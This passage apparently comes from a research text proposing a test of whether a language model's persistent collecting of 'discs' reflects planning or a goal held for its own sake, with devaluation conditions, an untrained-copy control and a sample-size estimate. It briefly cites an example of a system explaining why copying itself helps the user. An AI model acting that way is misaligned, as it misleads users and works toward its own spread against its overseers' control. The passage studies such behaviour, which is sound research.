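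If the persistence didn't shrink, it would be harder to interpret. It could mean the model treats discs as a goal in themselves, or that a stored value distorts its reasoning, as in Turner's example of a system that explains why copying itself helps the user.

The test should make the discs useless in two separate ways, by removing the value of the prize behind the door and by stopping the discs from opening it. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that changing only the rewards can't distinguish planning from a stored map of which states tend to follow which. A model with such a map would adjust at once to the first change but not to the second.

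To check whether training matters at all, Schulz and Scheuber would also give an untrained copy of the system a written account of the training and see whether it behaves like the trained one. If it does, reading about the training is enough to explain the result.

No one appears to have published this test on a language model. The test would need more runs than the key experiment. If longer thinking reduced useless collecting from 17% to 10%, researchers would need about 370 runs at each thinking time to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
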